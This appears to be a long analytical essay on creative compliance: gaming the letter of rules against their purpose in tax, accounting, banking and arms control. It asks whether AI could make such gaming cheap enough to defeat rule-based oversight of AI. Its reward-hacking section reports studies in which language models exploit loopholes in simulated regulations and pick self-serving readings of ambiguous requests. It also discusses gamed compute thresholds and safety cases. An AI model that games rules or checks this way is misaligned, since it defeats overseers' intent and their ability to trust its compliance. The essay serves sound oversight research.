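# Could AI Systems Automate Creative Compliance and Defeat Rule-Based Oversight of AI?

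## What creative compliance is and why it could matter for overseeing AI

Creative compliance is the practice of arranging one's affairs to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. It is best known from tax and accounting, but it can occur wherever a rule costs money to people who can afford advice. Governments have begun to supervise the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) through familiar kinds of rules, such as numerical thresholds, legal categories, and mandatory tests and reports. AI systems are also getting good at reading law and drafting documents, which is most of the labour that creative compliance takes. If AI makes that labour cheap, rule-based oversight, which checks whether companies satisfy stated requirements, could continue without restraining anyone.

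### What the term covers

Doreen McBarnet's 2001 working paper *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, which became a book chapter in 2003, describes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, and some complain but pay. Others don't comply, for example by inventing expenses or carrying cash abroad in a suitcase. People with enough money or know-how can have lawyers rework the legal form of what they do so that they can claim it falls outside a costly law or inside a favourable one.

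McBarnet points out that users of a creative compliance scheme can only claim it is legal until a court rules on it, and that many schemes succeed because nobody contests them. Even a scheme that fails in court looks like a losing argument about the law, which protects its users from the penalties and stigma of fraud.

McBarnet argues that the practice arises because law is always open to more than one reading and some people treat it as "a material to be worked on" instead of a policy to respect. These people look for gaps where the text is silent, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds they can get around. Ten years earlier, McBarnet and Christopher Whelan (1991) had connected the problem with formalism, which they described as a "narrow approach to legal control" built on clearly defined rules, literal reading and the legal form of a transaction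 (quoted in Sol Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance*, 2004).

In one of McBarnet's cases, the British government moved to put value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, and some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company while leaving them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT and reclaimed it, as a commercial business may. It then sold the hot water to the residence, and water carried no VAT. Each step followed the text of the law, and the tax on the fuel disappeared, although only the paperwork had changed and the same fuel still heated the same rooms. A residence that insulated its roof would also have paid less VAT, but by burning less fuel, as one expects a fuel tax to encourage.

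Unlike creative compliance, evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. A fuel merchant who sold for cash and kept the sale off the books would have evaded the tax. In practice people mix the two. McBarnet describes Australian barristers who owed millions in unpaid tax, which was ordinary non-compliance, and then went bankrupt amid suspicion that their families still held the assets, which looked like a creative use of bankruptcy law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct along this border "avoision". Under its three-part test, the conduct must keep to the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense compared with complying.

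Honest disagreement about an unclear rule is harder to separate from creative compliance, because the two can look identical from outside. The British tax authority, HMRC, tries to do so in its breakdown of uncollected tax. Its *Tax gaps* (2025) lists "legal interpretation" separately from avoidance, evasion, error and failure to take reasonable care. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure to come to terms with the tax gap* (2018), a critical blog post, quotes HMRC's definition, which covers cases where the taxpayer and HMRC read the law differently and so reach different tax bills, for instance over how to divide profits within a group of companies. The post also complains that the sum in this category had been growing. A well-advised company will present its scheme as a difference of interpretation, so the size of each category depends partly on how closely anyone has examined the schemes.

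People can also do the reverse of creative compliance, breaking the letter of a rule while keeping to its spirit. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021), in *Creative Non-compliance*, interviewed people in Britain who had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules in 2020. Many defended the purpose of those rules and thought they had broken only the letter. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to people who want to get round a rule, gives a clearer example, in which a parent brings a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. Its example of keeping to the letter but defeating the purpose is a company that discloses material risks in dense footnotes where no reasonable investor will find them.

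### Rules, standards and what each costs

Lawmakers write rules that people can game mostly because the alternative has drawbacks too. Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from a standard or principle, which gets its content when somebody applies it. For example, "no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard.

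Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, since someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later assesses their conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as a rule requires than as a standard does, because finding out what the rule requires costs them less.

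In a simplified comparison, a rule costs *F* more to draft than a standard but saves *s* each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds *F*/*s*. If careful drafting costs an extra £1 million and each application saves £500, the rule pays for itself after 2,000 applications. This is why speed limits, which are applied constantly, are numbers, while unusual conduct tends to fall under broad phrases.

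Creative compliance changes this calculation because the lawmaker may have to pay *F* more than once. British employers once avoided national insurance, a payroll levy, by paying large bonuses in shares. When the government extended the levy to anything traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine, which is easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange. If a rule needs ten drafts instead of one, the break-even point in the example rises from 2,000 applications to roughly 20,000. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a law review article, warns that repeated narrow rules may leave the law a step behind its target, but that broad standards inevitably cover conduct they should not.

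Scholars disagree about whether rules are more predictable than standards. Kaplow argues that they are, while McBarnet and Whelan doubt it. *Can we rely on law*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the two views and sides with Kaplow where the regulation is technical. But predictability also makes rules easier to game. An exact threshold shows an honest company where it stands, but it is just as useful to a company that wants to stop one unit short. McBarnet found that creative compliance works particularly well under rigid rules for this reason.

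### When the purpose itself is in dispute

Picciotto (2007), in the published version of *Constructing Compliance*, doubts the assumption in the definition so far that a rule has a purpose everyone can recognise. On this view, people may sincerely disagree about what a rule requires, and its meaning is settled only as taxpayers, advisers, officials and courts argue over it. Someone the regulator sees as playing games with a rule may believe they are complying with it.

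The 2004 draft separates three sources of this uncertainty. First, words depend on shared habits of use. "Umbrella" and "parasol", for example, refer to nearly the same object. Second, general terms have a clear core and a doubtful fringe, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued. Third, Hart's critic Lon Fuller held that even the core needs a judgement about what the rule is for, so people who disagree about the aim can also disagree about the easy cases. Picciotto tried this out by asking half a dozen staff at a tax research centre which expenses an employee may deduct from taxable income, and their answers differed significantly. He called the survey unscientific, though one might have expected that group to agree.

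His best example is the Vestey family, British meat importers who moved their headquarters to Argentina in 1915 to escape wartime tax rates on their worldwide business. Sir William Vestey told a Royal Commission that his Chicago competitors paid almost no British tax on their large sales in Britain. He proposed a turnover tax on imports and said he wanted "equality of taxation with the foreigner". He also wrote to the prime minister, offering to come home if the brothers could pay the same rate as the Americans. When no assurance came, the brothers took legal advice and set up a family trust in Paris, which received the rents from their properties around the world. Parliament legislated against such trusts in 1936 and 1938, and the tax authority assessed the brothers for £4 million, but in 1949 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the family.

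The trust defeated the purpose of the tax if that purpose was to tax British residents on foreign wealth they still controlled. But if the purpose was to tax competing businesses evenly, the Vesteys could argue that the rule itself defeated it. Picciotto thinks the tax authority kept losing such cases because it had no generally accepted reason for taxing that income.

The Lords also observed, however, that the brothers held their power over the trust jointly, while the statute referred to the power of a "person", in the singular. That detail fits his reading badly, because no theory of fair taxation exempts two brothers where one would have to pay. Parliament partly closed that gap in 1969. So the term survives the objection but applies to fewer arrangements. Some, like the Paris trust as a whole, are policy disputes in which one side has better lawyers, but others, probably including the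 boilers, defeat a rule on any serious account of its purpose.

AI rules are more exposed to this difficulty than tax law because they are new and courts have had little time to settle what they are for. Yew and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, as aiming both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that contrives to fit a product into the Act's exemption for scientific research can therefore claim, with some support from the text, that it is promoting innovation.

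### Reward hacking

Engineers see a similar problem, called reward hacking, when they train AI. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write documents or carry out tasks. Developers often improve it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for example by producing an answer that passes the automatic check without solving the problem.

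Liu, Mou and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) that regulations are built much like reward functions. Both set out measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both leave their intention partly unstated. McBarnet drew up nearly the same list from interviews with lawyers and accountants a quarter of a century earlier. When the researchers replaced the usual scoring tasks with simulated regulations, a model trained on the score alone found loopholes without being asked to.

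Creative compliance and reward hacking both satisfy a stated measure and miss its aim. But creative compliance, as McBarnet describes it, is deliberate, and the adviser has to understand what the law is for in order to get around it. Children can do this from an early age. *Loopholes*, a psychology paper, describes a child who was told to put the tablet down, put it down on the table and went on watching the film. Reward hacking doesn't require this understanding, because training strengthens a strategy that happens to score well, whether or not the model represents the purpose that the strategy defeats.

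Some models do behave more like the child. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested models whose instructions conflicted with a user's ambiguous request. The models tended to pick the reading that suited their instructions, such as taking "some" to mean one. This may or may not count as intent, but it matters more for oversight that the people involved need not intend anything improper either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI with access to the world's financial data and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally", would find hacks that are beyond human comprehension and that nobody would notice. The company in that scenario asked for something lawful, so a regulator would have trouble finding anyone who intended wrongdoing.

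### The argument in five premises

The case that AI could defeat rule-based oversight of AI runs as follows.

1. Rules leave gaps between their wording and their purpose.
2. Anti-avoidance principles, which let a court or regulator disregard an arrangement that meets the wording of a rule and defeats its purpose, close those gaps only where skilled people examine the conduct.
3. AI cuts the cost of finding gaps and of writing justifications for using them.
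4. Overseers do not gain equally from the same technology.
5. The oversight of AI rests on rules and documents of this kind.

Few people dispute that rules leave gaps. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* acknowledges that even AI systems designed to obey the law could use loopholes, since using them is legal by definition. How much the gaps matter depends on how many people exploit them. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) models firms that adapt to machine-readable regulation. In the model, making the rules more computable modestly raised the share of conduct close to the legal line, from 0.367 to 0.411. The share that appeared close to the line in the regulator's data rose much more, from 0.281 to 0.403, so part of the apparent increase in gaming came from existing gaming becoming easier to see.

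Skilled examination matters more than it seems to, because a principle cannot cancel bad schemes automatically. Someone has to notice the scheme, understand it and be willing to contest it, and McBarnet found British accounting regulators reluctant to use even the broad powers they had. The number of schemes therefore matters. An office that can properly examine fifty arrangements a year can cope with sixty, but if it received six hundred, most would go through unread.

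The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper legal work will lead to more creative compliance. *Can we rely on law* argues that many areas of law work only because hiring lawyers to avoid them is too expensive, and that AI is removing this protection. An essay in the Network Law Review predicts that AI will also make honest compliance nearly free, which would remove part of the motive for avoidance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to the development costs of affected systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for breaches. A company facing such costs and fines has reason to follow the letter of the law while escaping its substance. If AI makes the paperwork nearly free, a company that objected only to the paperwork has little reason to avoid the law. But a company barred from selling a profitable product would have the same motive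 as before, and AI would make avoidance cheaper.

Regulators can use AI too. *Can we rely on law* lists several advantages they have: they write the rules, they can take their time drafting them, and a government could reserve the strongest models for itself. But the essay also argues that their procedures are slow, that they adopt new tools late, and that they have to discover conduct a company already knows about. Its author expects companies to have the advantage if legal institutions stay roughly as they are, but is optimistic if those institutions prepare.

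Creative compliance could also matter because AI oversight depends on rules and documents. Some legal duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Others require compliance documents, which are reports and assessments a company produces to show that it meets a requirement. The most ambitious of these is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The supervised company writes the safety case, perhaps with help from the kind of AI system being assessed. This concern is much weaker where inspectors can test the system themselves.

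### What would count as defeat

"Defeat" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. In the narrowest case, a single requirement loses its effect. For example, if every developer trained its models just under a compute threshold and made up the difference by other means, the threshold would remain in law but apply to nobody. A reporting duty can fail less visibly, when every company files fluent, complete reports but readers can no longer tell a careful developer from a careless one. In the broadest case, a whole regime fails when companies behave as they would have without the law, even though the regulator's records show full compliance.

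A few successful schemes fall well short of that. VAT on fuel survived the boiler sales because ordinary households had no company to sell their boilers to. It was unfair that people without advisers paid, but the tax kept raising money. Cheap AI advice would change this by making the scheme available to ordinary households. Safety rules can tolerate less avoidance than taxes can. A tax still works if it collects nine-tenths of what it should, but a rule meant to keep a dangerous system off the market may fail completely if one company finds a way round it.

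## How detailed rules were beaten in accounting, banking and arms control

Accounting rules can tolerate less avoidance than tax rules, because one large hidden debt may ruin investors who relied on the accounts. The American energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of debt with the help of a rule based on a single percentage.

### Enron and the 3% test

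A company normally has to include in its accounts the debts of any business it controls, so that investors can see everything it owes. In the 1990s, American accounting practice made an exception for special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships with one narrow job, such as owning a building. A sponsor could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it, invested equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. The 3% figure came from staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, who regarded it as a minimum and thought the right level depended on the circumstances, but Enron treated it as the target.

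*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board, describes how this worked. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out a Californian pension fund's share of a partnership called JEDI for $383 million. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to put JEDI's debts on its own balance sheet. It therefore helped an employee, Michael Kopper, form an entity called Chewco to buy the share. No outside investor wanted to join. Barclays Bank lent Chewco $240 million under an Enron guarantee, JEDI itself advanced $132 million, and Chewco's owners contributed $11.5 million in equity, almost exactly 3% of the total.

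Kopper supplied only $125,000 of that equity. The other $11.4 million came from Barclays too, through two shell companies, as "equity loans". The documents resembled promissory notes but were titled "certificates" and promised "yield" instead of interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also wanted security, so JEDI paid $6.6 million in cash into accounts pledged to the bank. More than half of the equity was then no longer at risk, so Chewco failed the test. Without that deposit, Enron could at least have argued that it met the rule, while still backing the same debts.

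Other schemes relied on timing. In the second half of 1999, shortly before each quarter closed, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. It later bought back five of them, and the partnerships made a profit every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised beforehand to protect the buyer against loss in three of these deals, which would mean no real sale took place. They acknowledged that some of the repurchases could have innocent explanations.

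In October 2001, Enron announced a $544 million charge connected with one of Fastow's partnerships. Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then re-examined Chewco and decided that it should have been included in Enron's accounts from the start. The correction added $711 million to Enron's reported debt for 1997 and cut its 1998 profit of $703 million by $133 million. In 2003, American standard-setters replaced the 3% test for many such entities with a broader test based on who stands to bear most of the losses or receive most of the gains.

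British companies had achieved much the same result in the 1980s with what McBarnet calls the orphan subsidiary. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. So A took half the shares and appointed half the directors, and its bank did the same, but A's directors got two votes each and could outvote the bank's. Parliament widened the definition in 1989 to cover actual control. Companies then turned to 50-50 joint ventures in which, they claimed, neither partner had control.

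### Lehman's quarter-end sales

Investment banks fund themselves partly through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to take them back a few days later, repaying the cash with interest. Because this is in substance a loan, the bank normally keeps both the securities and the debt on its balance sheet. The American accounting standard allowed a bank to record a sale instead if it had given up control of the securities. A bank kept control if, among other things, the cash it received would cover substantially all the cost of replacing them, and the guidance gave 98% as a typical figure. In a transaction its staff called Repo 105, Lehman Brothers handed over $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, so the cash covered about 95% of the replacement cost, and Lehman recorded a sale.

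A hypothetical bank with $100 of assets and $5 of equity illustrates the effect. Its leverage, meaning assets divided by equity, is 20. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over securities worth $10.50 for $10 in cash, which it uses to repay other debts.

| | Assets | Debts | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $95 | $5 | 20 |
| After an ordinary repo | $100 | $95 | $5 | 20 |
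| After a Repo 105 | $90 | $85 | $5 | 18 |
| A week later, securities back | $100 | $95 | $5 | 20 |

In an ordinary repo, a new debt of $10 replaces the old ones. In a Repo 105, the bank takes the securities off its books, apart from 50 cents that it records as a right to buy them back, and doesn't list its promise to repay as a debt. Investors see only the quarter-end figure.

Lehman did this while investors were pressing banks to borrow less. Valukas (2010), the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, found in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that the bank had moved $38.6 billion off its balance sheet at the end of its 2007 financial year and $50.38 billion at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported net leverage, a version of the same ratio, of 12.1 that May, but the figure would have been 13.9 without Repo 105. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, treated a change of 0.1 as material in its papers.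 The deals cost more than ordinary repos with the same securities and mostly the same lenders, so Lehman can't have used them to get cheaper funding. One executive called the practice "another drug we r on" in an email two months before becoming Lehman's president.

Lehman also had internal rules for making the practice look routine. Staff were supposed to keep Repo 105 running throughout the month at about 80% of its month-end level, and to keep the month-end figure at no more than 120% of the daily average. Lehman broke these limits. A former financial controller told Valukas that the limits ensured a legitimate business purpose, but Valukas could see no reason for them except to keep the quarter-end spike from attracting attention.

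Valukas left open whether Repo 105 met the accounting standard. He based his case on disclosure, because Lehman's published accounts said it treated repos as borrowing, but it did not treat these that way. Lehman's board, the rating agencies and the government regulators all told him they had not known about Repo 105. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the auditor denied wrongdoing. The public learned of the scheme in March 2010, a year and a half after the bank collapsed. In 2011 the standard-setters dropped the test of whether the cash would cover replacement securities, which made the extra $5 useless.

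### The one-year line in bank capital rules

Some gaming needs no secrecy. The Basel Committee's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988), or Basel I, was an agreement among central banks on how much capital a bank must hold against the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It also covered credit lines that a company had arranged but not yet used, since the company might draw on them just as it got into trouble. For an ordinary corporate borrower the calculation was

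capital = 8% × conversion factor × unused credit.

The conversion factor was 50% for lines of more than a year and zero for lines of up to a year. A $100 million line therefore required $4 million of capital if it ran for two years and none if it ran for 364 days.

Banks responded with the 364-day credit line. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, found only 36 of these in their sample of US corporate lending before Basel I, after which they quickly became common. After the change, fees on the unused part of short lines fell relative to those on long lines by 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points, or roughly 15% of the average fee, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018). Nothing similar happened to the price of two-year lines compared with longer ones, or to the price of short-term loans, which got no special treatment, so a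 general fall in the cost of short-term borrowing is an unlikely explanation.

A 364-day credit line is a milder case than Enron's or Lehman's. It carries less risk than a five-year line because the bank really can refuse to renew it, but the risk does not fall to zero at 364 days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) reported that lenders were increasingly offering 364-day lines with options to extend for up to another 364 days, though the bank has no duty to grant the extension.

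Regulators have been narrowing the gap since 2004 and have not finished. The next agreement, Basel II, raised the factor for most short lines to 20%, and issuance dropped sharply from about 2004, three years before the final American rule. The latest version applies 40% to short and long lines alike. Clifford Chance's briefing *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (2026) dates this change to January 2025 in the European Union and January 2027 in Britain, while the United States has only a proposal. The new rules also set a factor of 10% for lines that the bank may cancel at any time, so the wording of a cancellation clause can now save capital, as the maturity date once did.

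### Warships built to treaty limits

Article 190 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited any new German armoured ship to 10,000 tons, which was meant to leave Germany with a coastal defence force. The article set no limit on guns. German designers saved weight with welding and diesel engines and produced the *Deutschland*, with six 11-inch guns. It outgunned any cruiser and could outrun nearly every battleship that could sink it. Germany debated the ship openly, and the other powers objected, but the treaty allowed a ship of 10,000 tons. However, the *Deutschland* and its two sister ships all exceeded the limit, the last by more than 2,000 tons. An Anglo-German agreement of 1935 replaced the restriction with a ceiling of 35% of British tonnage.

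The Washington Naval Treaty (1922) gave each major naval power a quota of aircraft carriers, but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons so that it would not count. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 counted carriers of any size, but left other gaps. It divided cruisers into two classes at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches. Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen guns of exactly that calibre, in mountings it could later exchange for 8-inch turrets, and made the exchange after leaving the treaty system. The London treaty also exempted small warships of up to 600 tons. Japan put so many weapons on the *Tomozuru*, a torpedo boat below that limit, that it capsized in a storm in 1934.

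Germany also moved work abroad. The Treaty of Versailles banned building or buying submarines in Germany, so in 1922 German shipbuilders opened a design office in the Netherlands. The office designed submarines for foreign navies, which kept German engineers in practice until Germany began building its own again in 1935.

### Volkswagen, which broke the rule

Volkswagen's diesel scandal was evasion rather than creative compliance, though it often appears in lists of gamed rules. American law limits the nitrogen oxides a car may emit, and regulators checked compliance by running cars through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software used speed, steering position and air pressure, among other signals, to recognise the test, and switched the emission controls fully on only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. American law specifically prohibits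 such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen hid this one from regulators, so it could not defend the software under any reading of the rule. An engineer who tuned an engine to run cleanly at the speeds in the test, without software to detect the test, would have been closer to creative compliance.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen the next year, at first over about 482,000 cars. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The European Union added a road test to its laboratory test in September 2017.

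Schemes that start with a clever reading of a rule often end with a false statement. Chewco broke the 3% rule it was designed to satisfy, and the Justice Department drew on the Powers committee's findings in its criminal complaint against Fastow. Lehman's reading of the accounting standard was arguable, but a note in its accounts was untrue. Germany understated the tonnage of its ships. One reason may be that exact compliance is hard. Enron needed a real investor and could not find one, and the German navy wanted more armour than a 10,000-ton ship could carry.

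### The moves that recur

The same six ways of getting around rules appear across these fields. Each changes something the rule measures while leaving what the rule was meant to control much the same.

| Move | Example | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a threshold | 364-day credit lines; the *Ryūjō* | The borrower's access to credit; a working carrier |
| Relabelling | Chewco's "equity loans" | Barclays expected its money back |
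| Timing | Repo 105; Enron's year-end sales | The assets came back after the reporting date |
| Splitting entities | Chewco; the orphan subsidiary | The parent kept the risk or the control |
| Moving jurisdiction | The Dutch submarine office | German engineers kept designing submarines |
| Performing only when tested | Volkswagen's software | Emissions on the road |

Most of the schemes combined several moves. Lehman, for example, used relabelling, timing and jurisdiction. It could not find an American law firm willing to write an opinion that the transfer was a true sale, so it obtained one under English law from Linklaters in London. American parts of the bank then sent their securities to the London subsidiary, which carried out the deals for them.

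### How much expert labour the schemes took

The cost of expertise varied far more than the size of the schemes, and Enron's schemes were the most labour-intensive. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Yet the law firm Vinson & Elkins drew up the papers for Chewco's first legal entities in about 48 hours. Investigating Enron's deals took much longer. The Powers committee's lawyers went through more than 430,000 pages and interviewed over 65 people. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* puts the length of a congressional committee's study of Enron's tax affairs at 2,700 pages.

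The advisers' share of the blame is disputed. *Enron scathed in report* (CNN Money, 2002) quotes a senior Andersen partner who dismissed the committee's findings as a "self-review" meant to shield Enron's leadership. His criticism of the committee's independence had some basis, since one of its three members had sat on Enron's board when it approved the partnerships. Andersen also said nobody had told it about the cash deposit behind Chewco's equity.

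Lehman needed much less advice. It began using Repo 105 in about 2001 under the Linklaters opinion, and then mainly needed staff to book the trades. A 364-day credit line took almost no expertise once somebody had thought of it, because a bank only had to change the date in a standard contract. The warships needed years of work by naval architects and shipyards. Volkswagen needed software engineers, and no honest lawyer could have written an opinion that its device was legal.

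Cheap AI drafting would therefore have helped Enron more than the others. The ship would still have had to be built, and Lehman would still have struggled to find a respectable firm to sign the opinion. However, a model that can search the laws of many countries might have found the English route sooner.

### Rules that held

These cases cannot show how often detailed rules are gamed, because famous failures are a biased sample. A rule that nobody beats leads to no scandal or bankruptcy examination, and nobody has counted the detailed rules that companies could have gamed but didn't.

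The 364-day line is the best answer to this objection, because the evidence covers a whole market and the economists did not select it for having ended in disaster. The evidence suggests that gaming was widespread but partial. Among companies that had two-year lines before Basel I and borrowed again afterwards, 17.4% took one-year lines and 17.6% took two-year lines again, so most chose some other length. A narrower group, the largest banks, exploited a related loophole before the 2008 crisis. They gave guarantees to separate entities holding loans and other assets, which reduced the capital the banks needed. Kisin and Manela (2016), who studied these guarantees in *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, describe the loophole as costly to use.

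By late 2007, Lehman's staff believed that no comparable bank still used anything like Repo 105, although Valukas did not check whether others had done so earlier. If the staff were right, the accounting rule was working for most of the industry while it failed at Lehman.

The Washington treaty's limits on battleships held better than its definition of a carrier. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped ships and laid down no new battleships from 1923 to 1936. Battleships took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch, and they could not be passed off as another type of ship. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the same navies competed in those instead, building many to the permitted maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

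## How anti-avoidance principles work and where they fall short

Treaty drafters added another limit for each new kind of warship. Parliament long did the same for each tax scheme it disliked. Since about 1980, British judges and then Parliament have also tried anti-avoidance principles, which are based on a law's purpose rather than its wording alone. These principles have been tested more thoroughly in tax law than in any other field.

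### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

In 1930 the Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising weekly payments to about a hundred of his employees. Frank Allman, a gardener who had worked for him for more than 27 years, was to get £1 18s a week for seven years, whether or not he went on working. The Duke paid surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. He could deduct such annual payments from his taxable income, but not wages.

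Allman went on gardening for the same total pay. The Duke's solicitors had told him in a letter that he was free to claim full wages on top of the new payments, but that they expected him to accept just enough in wages to bring his total up to his old wage. If he had earned £3 a week before, he now received £1 18s under the deed and £1 2s as wages, and the Duke deducted the £1 18s from his taxable income.

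The House of Lords ruled four to one for the Duke in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935). Lord Tomlin held that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that a court may not tax them on "the substance" of a transaction if its legal effect is different. Lord Atkin dissented. He also accepted the right to pay as little tax as possible, but he read the solicitors' letter as a contract in which Allman agreed to take the £1 18s as part of his wages, so in his view the legal effect and the substance were the same.

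Lord Macmillan expected few employers to copy the Duke, because the deeds bound him to pay people even if they stopped working. But advisers used the principle for schemes that carried no such risk. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) says that people routinely cite Lord Tomlin's words to defend even the most abusive schemes.

### Ramsay's two loans

W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, made a taxable gain of £187,977 in its 1973 financial year. It then bought a ready-made scheme to cancel the gain. The customer only had to state the amount, and the sellers filled in the documents.

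Ramsay paid £185,034 for shares in a company called Caithmead and made it two loans of £218,750, each at 11% interest. The terms allowed Ramsay to raise the rate on one loan once, if it lowered the other to match. A week later it set one rate at 22% and the other at zero. This made the 22% loan much more valuable, and Ramsay sold it for £391,481, a gain of £172,731. Caithmead's shares became nearly worthless because Caithmead owed the 22% loan, and Ramsay sold them for £9,387, a loss of £175,647. A finance house had supplied the money for the loans on terms that ensured it would get the money back.

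Ramsay argued that the loss counted in full but the gain was exempt, because the law did not tax an original lender's gain on a simple debt. The two had almost cancelled out, so Ramsay had lost hardly anything except its fees. The sellers themselves called the arrangement a "pure tax avoidance scheme" in their letter.

The House of Lords (1981) rejected the claim. Lord Wilberforce kept the Westminster principle but held that it did not oblige a court to look at each document "in blinkers". If the parties had planned a series of steps as one operation, the court could apply tax law to their combined result. On that view, Ramsay had made neither a gain nor a loss. Ramsay's lawyers had objected that Parliament should close such loopholes itself, as it had begun to do. Lord Wilberforce replied that leaving everything to Parliament would lose tax or overload Parliament with amendments, and most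 likely both.

### The retreat in Barclays Mercantile

For the next two decades judges disagreed about whether Ramsay had created a special doctrine against tax avoidance or had only confirmed that courts should read tax statutes sensibly, as they read any others.

Some schemes survived it. Prebble and Prebble, in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules … Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?*, describe one by Bowater, which wanted to sell land to a pipe manufacturer. A tax applied to land sales with a development value above £50,000. Bowater therefore sold each of five sister companies a one-fifth share in the undivided land for £36,000, and each of them sold its share to the manufacturer for £50,000. Each sister company made £14,000, well under the threshold. In 1988 the House of Lords accepted the five sales as genuine.

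The courts retreated most clearly in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004). Ireland's state gas company had built a pipeline from Scotland to Ireland. On the last day of 1993 it sold most of it to Barclays Mercantile, a leasing company, for about £91 million and leased it back for more than 31 years. Barclays Mercantile claimed capital allowances, which are tax deductions for the wear on business equipment. The tax authority refused the claim and lost in court. The judges held that the question is always whether the statute, properly read, applies to the facts.

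Lord Hoffmann, one of those judges, later wrote that the case had "killed off the Ramsay doctrine as a special theory of revenue law". Freedman (2007) quotes the remark in *Interpreting Tax Statutes* but is less sure, arguing that the same judges applied the Ramsay approach in another case on the day they denied it was a special principle. They may also have had good reason to let Barclays Mercantile win. Parliament offers allowances to encourage investment, but a business without taxable profits can't use them. If a bank buys the equipment, claims the allowance and leases the equipment to the business at a lower rent, the business gets some of the benefit. In *Lord Hoffmann, Tax Law and Principles* (2015), Freedman finds it extremely hard to say when such sharing stops serving the purpose of the allowance, and thinks reasonable people will draw the line in different places.

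The courts have still not settled when and how Ramsay applies. The judges of the UK Supreme Court disagreed about this in 2025, according to Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*.

### The general anti-abuse rule

In 2010, the British government asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, to study whether the country needed a general anti-avoidance rule in statute. Lord Hoffmann and Freedman both joined the study group. Freedman takes Hoffmann's involvement as a sign that judges could not handle abusive schemes without help from Parliament.

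The resulting rule, in the *Finance Act 2013*, has two tests. HMRC must first show that a tax advantage was the main purpose of an arrangement, or one of its main purposes. Most deliberate tax planning meets this test. HMRC must then show that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The factors listed in the Act include whether the result fits the policy behind the tax law, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

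Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if another person could reasonably think otherwise. HMRC must also obtain the opinion of an independent advisory panel before it finally applies the rule. If HMRC succeeds, it makes "just and reasonable" adjustments to the tax, and for arrangements since September 2016 it can add a penalty of 60% of the advantage removed.

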